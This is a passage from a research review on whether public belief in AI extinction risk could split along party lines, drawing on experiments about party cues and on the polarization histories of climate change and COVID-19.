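All of Lord's students also read both studies, so there was no comparison group that had read nothing. Taber and Lodge had no such group either, although they did measure attitudes before and after.

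Coppock's conclusion can hold even if people judge evidence unfairly. Someone can rate an argument as poor, resent the person making it, and still become slightly less sure of their own position. Low ratings for opposing evidence, such as those Taber and Lodge's students gave, therefore don't show that the evidence failed to persuade, and neither does the biased reading that Druckman and Bolsen found.

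In a more recent experiment, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their position on a political issue they cared about and rated how far they agreed with a summary of it. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that the researchers had told to pose as a supporter of one of the parties and to agree or disagree with the participant. Afterwards they rated the same summary again. People whose chatbot posed as a supporter of the other party and disagreed with them neither hardened nor softened their position, compared with people whose chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed.

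This setting favoured backlash about as much as an experimenter could arrange without real hostility, since the opponent was openly from the other side and people had chosen a subject that mattered to them. But the evidence is limited because the comparison group also had a conversation, in which a like-minded partner could have strengthened their views, and because the researchers had told the chatbot to stay civil. People with firm opinions also have less room to move than people who know little about AI.

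The objection to Lord's measure doesn't apply to Kahan's study, because his group asked readers for their opinions, not for reports of how their opinions had changed. Sample size could account for some of the split he found. Comparing how far two halves of a sample have moved takes about four times as many people as measuring the movement of the whole sample with the same precision, and only 350 people read Kahan's paragraphs. A small experiment that finds a split is more likely than a large one to have found a fluke or an exaggerated difference.

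The messages also differed. Most persuasion experiments give people information that argues for one side, whereas Kahan's readers received a paragraph on each side. Someone who took the risks more seriously and someone who took the benefits more seriously would end up further apart without either reacting against anything they read. Guess and Coppock's finding that backlash is rare does not rule this out.

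### How two people can hear the same debate and disagree more

Suppose, for example, that Ruth and Carl both think there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. They hear a university researcher warn of the danger and then a technology investor dismiss it. Ruth trusts the researcher and thinks the investor would dismiss the danger even if it were real. Carl thinks academics always raise alarms and investors know what AI can do.

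The calculation is easier in odds than in percentages. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief, a person multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(hearing the message if the claim is true) / P(hearing the message if the claim is false)

Ruth thinks the researcher would be three times as likely to give a warning if the danger were real than if it were not, so the warning triples her odds. She thinks the investor's dismissal is almost no evidence either way, so she multiplies her odds by only 0.9. Carl multiplies his by 1.1 for the warning and by one third for the dismissal. Ruth ends with odds of 0.25 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.675, and Carl with 0.25 × 1.1 × ⅓ = 0.092.

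| What they have heard | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Only the warning | 43% | 22% |
| Only the dismissal | 18% | 8% |
| Both | 40% | 8% |

They agreed before the debate and are 32 points apart after it. The warning made both more worried and the dismissal made both less worried, so an experiment testing for backlash would find none. They can diverge just by giving the same messages different weights.

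Neither Ruth nor Carl needs to be irrational. Both follow Bayes' rule and respond to every message in the direction it argues for. They disagree about who is reliable, which they can reasonably do if they have had different experiences of universities and businesses. They may both be wrong about the researcher and the investor, but they cannot find that out from the debate alone.

It would be different if they chose whom to trust by whether they liked the conclusion. One way to find out is to swap the speakers' positions. If the investor issued the warning and Carl tripled his odds, he would be trusting the person. If he decided instead that this investor was a fool, he would be reasoning towards a conclusion. Kahan's experiment switched the experts' positions in this way, and the groups followed the expert. Shared values are a doubtful reason to believe someone about the toxicity of tiny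 particles, but they are some guide to whether the speaker has one's interests in mind.

The students in the death penalty experiment are harder to defend. Doubting a surprising result can be reasonable. If a living room thermometer reads 60 degrees Celsius, most people suspect the thermometer. Doubt can justify giving an unwelcome study no weight, but it can't justify moving further from the study's conclusion, unless the reader thinks the source so dishonest that its claims are evidence against themselves. A student who dismissed the opposing study and believed the one that supported his view could reasonably become more confident, but only if he had a better reason to doubt the opposing study than disliking its result.

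### When a debate over a new issue should divide people

In the example, the product of the two multipliers determines how each person's view changes, and it is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for Ruth and 1.1 × ⅓ = 0.37 for Carl. If Ruth had trusted both speakers equally, with multipliers of 3 and ⅓, the messages would have cancelled and left her at 20 percent. If Carl had trusted neither, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, he would also have stayed at about 20 percent. So a trusting person and a cynical person can hear the same debate and not move apart. People diverge when they trust opposite sides. A survey therefore needs to measure trust in the people who dismiss the danger as well as trust in scientists.

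When individuals move apart, their parties move apart only if trust follows party lines. Suppose 60 percent of one party's supporters are like Ruth and 40 percent are like Carl, with the proportions reversed in the other party. After hearing both messages, the average supporter puts the chance of extinction at 27.5 percent in the first party and 21.2 percent in the second. The parties are only about 6 points apart, even though the Ruths and Carls within each are 32 points apart. This resembles what Kahan's group found, a visible division by worldview and a much weaker one by party.

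The gap can grow as the debate continues. If Ruth and Carl hear a second researcher and a second investor, and each new speaker adds as much information as the first, Ruth rises to 65 percent and Carl falls to 3. They should not adjust this far if the newcomers only repeat the first pair, since a repeated claim isn't new evidence. People may miss this when ten social media accounts make the same argument.

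A recognizable speaker or theme can set this off. Party labels are the most obvious signal, but the nanotechnology paragraphs show that content alone can sometimes be enough. Communicators may be able to limit the damage. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) found in survey experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes that warning people about attempts to politicize the science made those attempts less effective and increased the influence of scientific consensus. Such a warning would be harder to give about AI extinction, because experts disagree about the size of the risk.

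Cultural cognition does not clearly predict who would take which side on AI. Egalitarians and communitarians might welcome a warning that justifies regulating large companies, but they might also distrust it as advertising because the heads of some of those companies signed it. Individualists dislike restrictions on business, but some of the warnings come from entrepreneurs they may admire. Hierarchical people tend to resist alarms that challenge those in charge, but here some of those in charge raised the alarm. As long as these signals conflict, trust in each side of the debate may be spread fairly evenly across worldviews, and hearing both sides would not divide people much. That would change if a different kind of speaker came to dominate each side.

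Experiments have seldom tested AI warnings together with arguments dismissing them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people across three experiments news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risk without lowering concern about present harms. This shows that a warning can persuade, which both accounts of opinion predict. But because each person saw only one kind of headline, the experiments can't show what happens when people see a warning and a dismissal together.

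YouGov's April 2023 wording experiment came closer, because one version of its question included both the technology leaders' fears and the critics' reply. But it asked about pausing AI development, not extinction, and its groups were too small to show whether Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions while the overall result stayed steady.

A proper test would need far more people. Suppose researchers compared people in two parties who heard both sides with people who heard nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point widening of the party gap in belief in AI extinction, by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 12,500 respondents. They would need about 7,400 if they also questioned the same people beforehand and the two sets of answers correlated at .64, as in Annenberg's panel on AI's national impact. They would also have to measure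 trust in the speakers before anyone heard them, because some people would later adjust their trust to suit the conclusion.

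## How much do party cues change opinions, and when do they override arguments?

In Kahan's nanotechnology experiments, readers followed invented experts who seemed to share their values. Party labels are a more familiar signal. Political scientists have tested how far supporters follow their party by attaching its label to a little-known technology and to policies that voters had argued about for years.

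### A ban on an unfamiliar technology

For *Who Toes the Party Line?*, Kam (2005) had 309 students at a large university in the American Midwest read a newspaper article in 2001 and 2002 about food irradiation, the use of radiation to kill germs in food. Kam chose the subject because it got little attention and the parties had taken no clear stand on it. The article said that the state legislature was about to debate a ban, and it gave everyone the same arguments for and against. One version had Democrats proposing the ban and Republicans opposing it, another reversed the parties, and a third mentioned only "proponents" and "opponents". Because chance decided which version each student read, any tendency to side with one's own party had to come from the party labels.

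Kam found that the 247 students who leaned towards a party liked the ban more, on average, when their own party proposed it, and less, by about as much, when the other party did. She measured political awareness by asking which offices four public figures held, including Tony Blair and William Rehnquist, the Chief Justice. She also measured trust in scientific innovation, the value most obviously relevant to the ban, and found it was almost unrelated to party.

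| Political awareness | Trust in scientific innovation | Chance of supporting the ban if own party proposes it | Chance if the other party proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Low | 61% | 19% |
| Highest | Low | 81% | 79% |
| Highest | High | 19% | 17% |

Among the least aware students, the label changed support by 42 points, and trust in science made essentially no difference. Among the most aware, the label made a difference of about 2 points and trust in science about 62. Both groups had read the same arguments, so the least aware students followed the label even though they had other information to go on.

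The contrast is less secure than it looks in the table. The "highest" row describes students who got all four questions right, while the average score was about a third of the maximum. By Kam's estimates, the label still had about two-thirds as much effect on a student with an average score as on one who knew none of the answers. She also used a one-tailed test to compare the least and most aware students, and the more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .07. When she analysed her two rounds of students separately, the results were in the same direction but weaker.

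In Kam's study, how much students liked hard thinking did not predict whether they followed the party label, though it did predict whose opinions lasted in Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth. Kam measured this trait with only two questions, and the answers didn't correlate very well, so her null result is weak evidence.

It is not clear which value would guide opinions on AI extinction the way trust in science guided opinions on irradiation. People who trust scientists have a reason to oppose a ban on irradiation, but scientists have both warned of AI extinction and dismissed the risk. Politically aware people may find that their values don't settle the question, and party labels might then influence them more than they did in Kam's experiment.

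An issue can also become partisan without any party adopting it. Kam later studied the American dispute over making school lunches more nutritious, a goal she expected nearly everyone to share. According to Vanderbilt University's *How even school lunches can become a partisan issue* (2020), she suspected that people were divided because the campaign's chief advocate was Michelle Obama, and she found that a polarizing advocate can politicize even a seemingly uncontroversial topic. A warning about AI could become partisan the same way if one party's supporters disliked its best-known advocate.

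### Leaders who take the other side

Republicans who agree with a Republican leader may be following the leader, or they may simply share the leader's conservative views. Researchers could separate these explanations with Donald Trump, because he took both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his 2016 campaign. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) asked one group for their opinions without mentioning Trump, a second group after telling them about a liberal position he had taken, and a third after telling them about a conservative one.

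The issues included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage. In the liberal version, for example, people learned that Trump had said he supported a minimum wage above $10 and then gave their own view, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, a news article from BYU, the researchers' university. The people most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative, were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, Trump approvers and self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does.

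Trump may be an unusually strong cue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* mentions that Barber and Pope found a similar but smaller effect of Barack Obama's positions on Democrats. By contrast, Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) found in experiments from the 2008 presidential election that learning John McCain or Obama backed a policy did not persuade the candidate's own side, but turned the other side against the policy. President Bush's endorsement had the same effects. If that is the more typical result, the parties could divide over AI mainly because people turn against policies backed by a leader they dislike.

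Conservatives who followed Trump to a liberal position on the minimum wage had to go against what they had probably heard for years. Neither party has a long-standing position on whether AI could cause human extinction, so a popular leader who took either side would probably meet less resistance from supporters.

These experiments measure opinions a minute or two after the cue. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same Danish voters five times over a period when parties suddenly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), they report that voters' opinions changed immediately and substantially when their party switched, even if the new position contradicted what they had thought before. Many of these voters already had a view of the welfare state, so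 people with no view of AI extinction would probably be no harder to move.

The Danish case also shows that an opinion tied to a party can last for years while the party's line stays the same, and change within weeks when the line does. People who hold such an opinion resist the other side's arguments better than they resist their own party's leaders, so the strength of the attitude depends on where the message comes from.

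Gabriel Lenz, whose work Zaller called perhaps the firmest evidence of leaders' influence, developed a way to tell whether voters adopt the views of a candidate they already prefer or choose a candidate who agrees with them. If a candidate's supporters favour a plan more than the opponent's supporters do by the end of a campaign, either explanation is possible. Researchers can't tell which is right from one poll, but they can by interviewing the same people before and after the plan becomes prominent.

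Suppose two candidates have 100 supporters each, and 50 in each camp favour the plan in August. By November, 60 of the first candidate's supporters and 40 of the second's favour it, and nobody has changed candidate. Some voters must have changed their view of the plan to match their candidate's. If voters had instead moved to the candidate who shared their August view, some would have changed candidate and opinions on the plan would have stayed the same.

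In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz applied this reasoning to panel surveys from several countries. He found that far more voters adopted their candidate's views than chose a candidate because of those views. In the 2000 American presidential race, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest part of their Social Security contributions, which pay for public pensions, in the stock market. Voters who learned during the campaign where Bush and Gore stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Much as in Zaller's model, they had to learn the position before they could adopt it.

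When a party changes its position, it also gives reasons, and its supporters are more likely to hear and trust them. The Danish voters and Lenz's Americans in the panel studies might therefore have responded to the reasons as well as to the label. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies the label and the arguments independently.

### Do cues switch off arguments?

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen had liberal and conservative students read about a welfare policy that was either generous or strict, and told them that one party or the other supported it. Changing the policy from generous to strict shifted their attitudes by 15 to 21 percent, while reversing the party cues shifted them by 25 to 43 percent. The students denied that their party had influenced them but thought it would influence other people.

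John Bullock got a more encouraging result in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two experiments, people read a description of a proposed policy and learned where party politicians stood on it. The description affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues didn't reduce how much they thought about the policy. Bullock argues that cues are influential outside the laboratory because people seldom get even a modest description of what a policy would do, so they have little else to base an opinion on.

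*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Erik Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) varied how divided the parties seemed, which neither of the experiments above did. Its two issues were oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill offering legal status to people who had entered the United States illegally as children. Participants read one argument for and one against, each either strong or weak. Some learned nothing about the parties' positions, some learned that the parties leaned different ways but were not far apart, and some learned that the parties were far apart and each largely united.

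When the parties seemed only mildly divided, people sided with the stronger argument, whatever their party's position, but when the parties seemed polarized, people followed their party even if it had the weaker argument. They also rated that argument as more effective and were more confident in the opinions they formed. Certainty is one feature of strong attitudes. If the result holds for AI, a polarized debate could make people feel sure about extinction risk without teaching them anything about it.

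The 2013 experiment split its participants into 26 groups, and according to Pate and colleagues, the smallest had 44 people. Groups that small make it hard to tell whether polarization weakened the arguments.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 current policy issues with 4,531 American partisans. Some participants saw a message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some got both. The leaders' positions often changed opinions more than the messages did. But the messages persuaded people about as well when they knew their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

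A party cue can shift opinion more than an argument does without cancelling the argument's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of each party's supporters believe the extinction claim, and a warning raises this by 5 points. Party A's leader then endorses the claim and Party B's leader rejects it, each moving their own supporters 8 points toward the leader's position. If these effects add, belief rises to 53 percent in Party A and falls to 37 percent in Party B, where it would have been 32 percent without the warning.

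| What people receive | Party A agrees | Party B agrees | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| The warning | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| The leaders' positions | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| Both, if the effects add up | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| Both, if an opposing cue cancels the warning | 53% | 32% | 21 points |

Tappin and his colleagues' results resemble the fourth row. In that row, the warning raises belief by the same amount among members of both parties, as Coppock's parallel updating predicts, but the parties still end up 16 points apart. The experiment suggests that arguments can persuade people across party lines, but it gives no reason to expect the parties' views to stay close once their leaders disagree.

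The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. Tappin's participants read messages that argued against their leader's position, so they had only the leader's word to weigh against those arguments. Druckman's participants saw an argument from each side, and a party cue could help them decide which one to believe. Ruth and Carl came to disagree in the same way, except that they trusted researchers or investors rather than a party. A public debate over AI extinction would offer many arguments on both sides, so in that respect it would be more like Druckman's 2013 experiment. But Tappin's 2023 study had a larger sample and covered far more issues, which counts in its favour.

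### Advice or loyalty?

People may follow a party cue because they treat it as advice. Someone with no time to study a bill can sensibly ask what politicians she usually agrees with think of it. Opposition from her own party, or support from the other party, suggests that the bill would hurt people like her. On this view, cues should matter most when people know little and trust the source, and matter less as people get better information.

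Alternatively, people may follow the cue because they want to side with their party, and then look for reasons, which is directional reasoning in Kunda's sense. If so, the cue should matter more when something reminds people of their party identity, and extra information won't necessarily weaken its effect.

Many of the results fit both the loyalty account and the advice account. Barber and Pope interpret their findings as loyalty, but a conservative who trusts Trump might take his support for a higher minimum wage as evidence that it would do less harm than she had thought. Kam's least aware students might have been taking advice or siding with their party. Tappin's experiment seems to fit the advice account, since people combined the leader's position with the evidence as if each were a separate piece of information. Cohen's students seem more like loyalists, because people who knowingly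 take advice should be able to say so, though people are often wrong about what influenced them.

Measuring effort is a better way to tell the accounts apart, because a cue that works as a shortcut should save people time. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated reasoning and political parties*, found that party cues made people take longer to answer, and concluded that people were working to justify their party's position. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, found something similar in two survey experiments on a made-up American trade agreement. People who learned that their own party opposed the agreement, or that the other party supported it, liked it less and were more likely to look for further information. They would have had less reason to keep searching if the cue had been a satisfactory shortcut.

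Ma and Miles don't think loyalty explains their results either. Encouraging cues, such as support from one's own party, changed opinions little. Discouraging cues had no significant effect on opinions of tax or youth employment policies. Ma and Miles suggest that bad news about a trade deal lowers support by making people anxious about who will lose from it. Many people also expect to lose something from AI. If they react the same way, a party's opposition to an AI treaty might reduce support for it more than the party's endorsement would increase it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

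The energy law experiment by Bolsen and colleagues showed that a prompt about party identity also changes how people respond to a cue. Pate and colleagues summarize an experiment by Kevin Mullinix, published in 2016, that used proposals about tax cuts and education. It varied the parties' positions, how polarized they seemed and whether a proposal would affect the participant directly. All three influenced how much people supported the proposals and how strong they thought the arguments were.

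Both motives probably operate, in different proportions for different people. If supporters treat party cues as advice, they would probably discount a leader who has no special knowledge of AI extinction risk or who has a financial interest in the answer. They would probably also revise their view after a serious AI accident, whatever the leader says. If they follow cues out of loyalty, a partisan gap would be much more likely to last through such events.

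The extinction claim is also partly about how AI systems will behave. A party may be a reasonable guide to whether a law suits its voters, but politicians have no particular expertise in whether advanced AI would escape human control. People therefore have less reason to adopt a leader's view on that question than on a tax, though they may be no less inclined to do so.

### Why experiments move the people whom politics leaves alone

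In Zaller's polarization pattern, the most aware supporters of each party end up furthest apart. But in Kam's experiment, the party gap was largest among the least aware, and Barber and Pope found that people with little political knowledge were among the most willing to follow Trump. Taken at face value, these results contradict Zaller.

Most of the conflict comes from the difference between receiving a cue and responding to it. An experiment shows the cue to everybody, but in ordinary life people who ignore politics often never learn where the parties stand, as Dobrzynska and Blais found in Canada's free trade election. An experiment therefore measures how people respond when a cue reaches them, while the effect on the public also depends on how many people it reaches.

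However, reception alone doesn't reconcile the findings. If the most aware people hardly respond to party labels, as in Kam's experiment, hearing every party message wouldn't divide them by party. Their values must also differ by party to produce Zaller's pattern. As Kam points out, the least aware reach their party's position by following the label, if they know it, while the most aware can reach it by following their own values, if those values agree with the party's line.

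Kam's estimates can illustrate this with a hypothetical country where Party A proposes the ban on irradiation and Party B opposes it. She found almost no relationship between party and trust in science among her students, but in this country 60 percent of Party A's supporters have low trust in science and 40 percent high, with the proportions reversed in Party B. Among the most aware, 56 percent of Party A's supporters and 42 percent of Party B's would support the ban, a gap of 14 points. About 12 of those points come from values and would exist even if nobody had mentioned the parties.

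| Who hears the party cue | Party gap among the least aware | Party gap among the most aware |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as in an experiment | 42 points | 14 points |
| 5% of the least aware, 90% of the most aware | 2 points | 14 points |
| 80% of the least aware, everyone among the most aware | 34 points | 14 points |

The middle row shows Zaller's pattern, in which the most aware people divide and the least aware barely do. The bottom row might describe the last weeks of a presidential campaign about AI. People's values and ways of thinking are the same in every row, and only how widely the cue has spread differs. The divide could reverse if people's values ran against their party's line. If 60 percent of Party A's supporters trusted science instead, its most aware supporters would back the ban about 10 points less than Party B's, even though Party A proposed it.

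On an old issue like immigration, a well-informed Republican may already know Trump's position and have adjusted to it, so telling her again in an experiment will have no effect. This is another form of the pretreatment problem, and it could make knowledgeable people in Barber and Pope's study look more independent than they are. It can't explain Kam's result, because the parties had no position on irradiation.

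Lack of political knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain why people follow party cues. Strong partisans usually follow politics more closely than others, yet Barber and Pope found that strong Republicans readily accepted Trump's cue whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Political knowledge gives people more to weigh against a cue, while party attachment gives them more reason to accept it, and a person can have a lot of both. A forecast of whether views on AI extinction risk will polarize would need to measure the two separately.

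### Cues attached to AI

Few Americans seem to have received a clear party cue on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump. On regulating AI, 24 percent said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any policy in the survey, including 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. The parties' supporters still disagreed about who would do better, but less than they did on other issues. Some of that disagreement may be a general preference for one's own candidate, which people can express without knowing what either candidate thinks about AI. According to *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on case studies and a survey of legislators, AI policy also began without established partisan cues for lawmakers and with broad support from both parties.

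The experiments reported so far that randomize party or identity on AI questions don't test whether a party cue changes belief in extinction risk from AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close to a cue experiment. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI. Each participant read about a Democratic or Republican candidate, chosen at random, who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power stations that data centers need. Participants then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

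Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the states Trump had won most heavily, even among Trump voters, but helped them among Republicans in strongly Democratic states. Trump had recently signed an executive order seeking a light national framework for AI in place of state laws. If his supporters had adopted his position, preemption would not have hurt Republican candidates in the states he won most heavily. But they may not have known his position, or they may have disliked the policy more than they cared about his view of it.

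The experiment can show which positions lose a candidate votes, but it can't show whether a party's position changes what people think about AI, because participants judged the candidate rather than the policy. If a participant said that a Republican's support for preemption would put him off, the researchers still don't know whether he would have liked preemption better if Democrats had proposed it. Toscano and Stone also advise treating people's reports of how they would vote cautiously.

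In another part of the survey, people rated real quotations about AI without knowing who had said them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Thirty-two percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and 31 percent disagreed. Hiding the names kept feelings about the speakers out of the answers. Some Democrats, for example, might have stopped agreeing with Hawley's statement if they had learned it was his. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to show the names to half the sample and compare the answers.

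*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial now under way, concerns economic and cultural identity instead of party. It was registered at Villanova University on 20 August and is due to end on 1 November. Between 600 and 800 people first say what they expect AI to do. A third then reflect on belonging to an economic group, a third reflect on belonging to a cultural group, and the rest do neither. Everyone then divides $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and says how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registration had no results when it was last updated on 6 September.

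The trial could show whether people change what they want done about AI when they think of themselves as, for example, workers or members of a religious group. That would be evidence about salience, because the treatment brings an identity to mind without stating the group's position, as a party or identity cue in the strict sense would. The listed outcomes do not include extinction.

The sample can also detect only large differences in treatment effects between identity groups. With 800 people, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations between two groups, or roughly 25 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It would probably miss much smaller differences, so a null result would not rule out that identity divides people over AI.

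Kam's design would suit the extinction claim well. Participants could read an article containing the same warning and the same dismissal in one of three versions. Democratic leaders would accept the warning and Republican leaders reject it in the first, the parties would switch positions in the second, and the third would mention no party. Researchers would need to measure trust in AI scientists, technology companies and government beforehand, and question participants again some weeks later to see whether their opinions lasted. The experiment would work best while few people know where the parties stand, because after that the reversed version will look like a mistake to anyone who follows the news.

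## Why did some new science issues divide the parties and others not?

Outside the laboratory, a party cue reaches the public only if politicians choose to give it and news outlets carry it to people who mostly aren't looking for it. Americans have met many unfamiliar risks since the 1980s, and only some have divided Democrats from Republicans. Climate change and COVID-19 did, but genetically modified food did not, despite decades of argument. Americans reacted so differently to two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that Dan Kahan, who ran the nanotechnology experiments, used them as a natural comparison.

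### Climate change: a gap that took twenty years

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, and 22 percent told Gallup in 1992 that they did not understand it at all. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 18 that combined the six answers, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican in 1990, 2 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

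The first sign of a party gap on global warming itself came in the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, interviewed 688 adults just before the campaign and 725 others just after it. They counted 12 television stories on the subject in the three months before October and 224 in the next three. Clinton and Vice President Gore warned of the danger, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt.

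The share of people who thought the world had probably been warming rose only from 77 to 79 percent overall. But it rose from 73 to 87 percent among strong Democrats and from 68 to 69 percent among strong Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 5 to 18 points. People also became surer of their opinions and quicker to state them, and the share who called the issue extremely important to them personally rose from 9 to 11 percent. Some opinions had therefore begun to firm up within about three months, although the share who thought they knew much about the issue did not change.

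The split was largest among people who said they knew least. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article by the same researchers in the magazine *Resources*, reported that the gap between strong partisans grew from 1 to 20 points among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, and from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. This resembles the result of Kam's food irradiation experiment. However, the groups were small. If each side's strong partisans made up a sixth of each sample, chance alone would change the overall gap by 13 points or more about one time in ten.

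Gallup's polls suggest that the split did not last, or did not reach beyond the strongest partisans. In 1998, Gallup found that almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. The 1998 figures below come from Guber, and the later ones come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), which analysed ten annual Gallup polls.

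| Year | Democrats who say warming's effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 point |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |

The partisan gap on global warming opened because Democrats became more convinced while Republicans hardly moved at first. After 2007, Democrats' views held steady, but the share of Republicans who were convinced fell by 17 points in three years. On another question, both parties moved in the same direction. Gallup found that between 1997 and 2008, the share expecting global warming to seriously threaten them in their lifetime rose from 21 to 29 percent among Republicans and from 36 to 50 percent among Democrats.

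By the 2000s, global warming divided the parties most among people who said they understood it best. In McCright and Dunlap's pooled data for 2001 to 2010, 79 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans who said they understood global warming very well thought it had begun, a gap of 42 points. Among those who claimed less understanding, the gap was 18 points. Perhaps the 1997 cues first reached people who had little knowledge to weigh against them, and a decade of coverage then taught attentive partisans their party's arguments. But hearing their party's position many times may also have made people feel that they understood the subject.

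### Whose cues turned Republicans against climate science?

McCright and Dunlap emphasize organized opposition to climate science. From the early 1990s, conservative think tanks, with money from foundations and from oil and coal companies, promoted the few scientists who disputed the evidence for climate change. Republican leaders in Congress began attacking the evidence too after their party won control in 1994. Reporters who felt obliged to present both sides gave the doubters more prominence than their scientific standing warranted. Limits on emissions also conflicted with Republican commitments because they meant regulating markets, restricting the use of property and perhaps accepting an international treaty.

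Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020) puts more weight on cues from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism and compared it over time with a computer analysis of news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 people and concluded that Republicans had reacted against a position they associated with the other party. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organization, similarly argues that conservatives heard about the danger of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed.

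The news coverage of 1997 fits this account rather well. Between October and December, only 15 percent of newspaper stories and 8 percent of television stories expressed any outright doubt that warming existed. Yet the share of strong Republicans who expected future warming fell from 66 to 55 percent as they saw who was warning about it.

The two explanations are compatible, and they are hard to separate using evidence from the 2000s. Democrats talk most about climate when they are trying to pass laws, which is also when Republican politicians and industry groups attack hardest. The recession that began in late 2007 may also have lowered concern about climate. Guber found that worry about air and water pollution declined over the same years, which suggests that some of the fall in climate concern had little to do with climate.

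The broader claim that public doubt followed leaders of some kind has better support. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their climate scepticism but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. He also found that climate opinion changed with the amount of ideological cueing across periods, countries and experimental conditions. Doubt about evolution shows that people can reject a scientific consensus without prompting from politicians, presumably because churches and families supply the reasons.

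### COVID-19: a gap within weeks

Doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January 2020. *Elusive Consensus* (Jon Green and colleagues, 2020) analysed tweets about it by members of Congress up to the end of March. It measured the difference between the parties' messages by training a program to guess each author's party from the text and checking how often it was right. The difference peaked in mid-February. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed public health and workers, while Republicans stressed China and business.

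The partisan gap over the coronavirus was already large in mid-March 2020, when a Pew Research Center poll found that 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the population. In Pew's next poll, later that month, both figures had risen by 19 points, to 78 and 52 percent, so the gap remained 26 points. By July, Democrats had risen to 85 percent and Republicans had slipped to 46, a gap of 39 points.

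In *Partisanship, Health Behavior, and Policy Attitudes in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky found the same division in behaviour among 3,000 Americans surveyed in late March 2020. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say they had adopted the precautions that health officials recommended, and party predicted people's responses more consistently than anything else the researchers measured. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and some of the difference may have reflected real differences in danger, because the virus had reached big Democratic cities first. These surveys also don't show a time before the gap, because party leaders had already been sending different messages for weeks when the surveys began.

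Sol Hart, Sedona Chinn and Stuart Soroka (2020) found that newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists between March and May of that year, while network television mentioned the two about equally often.

### Genetically modified food: twenty years of argument

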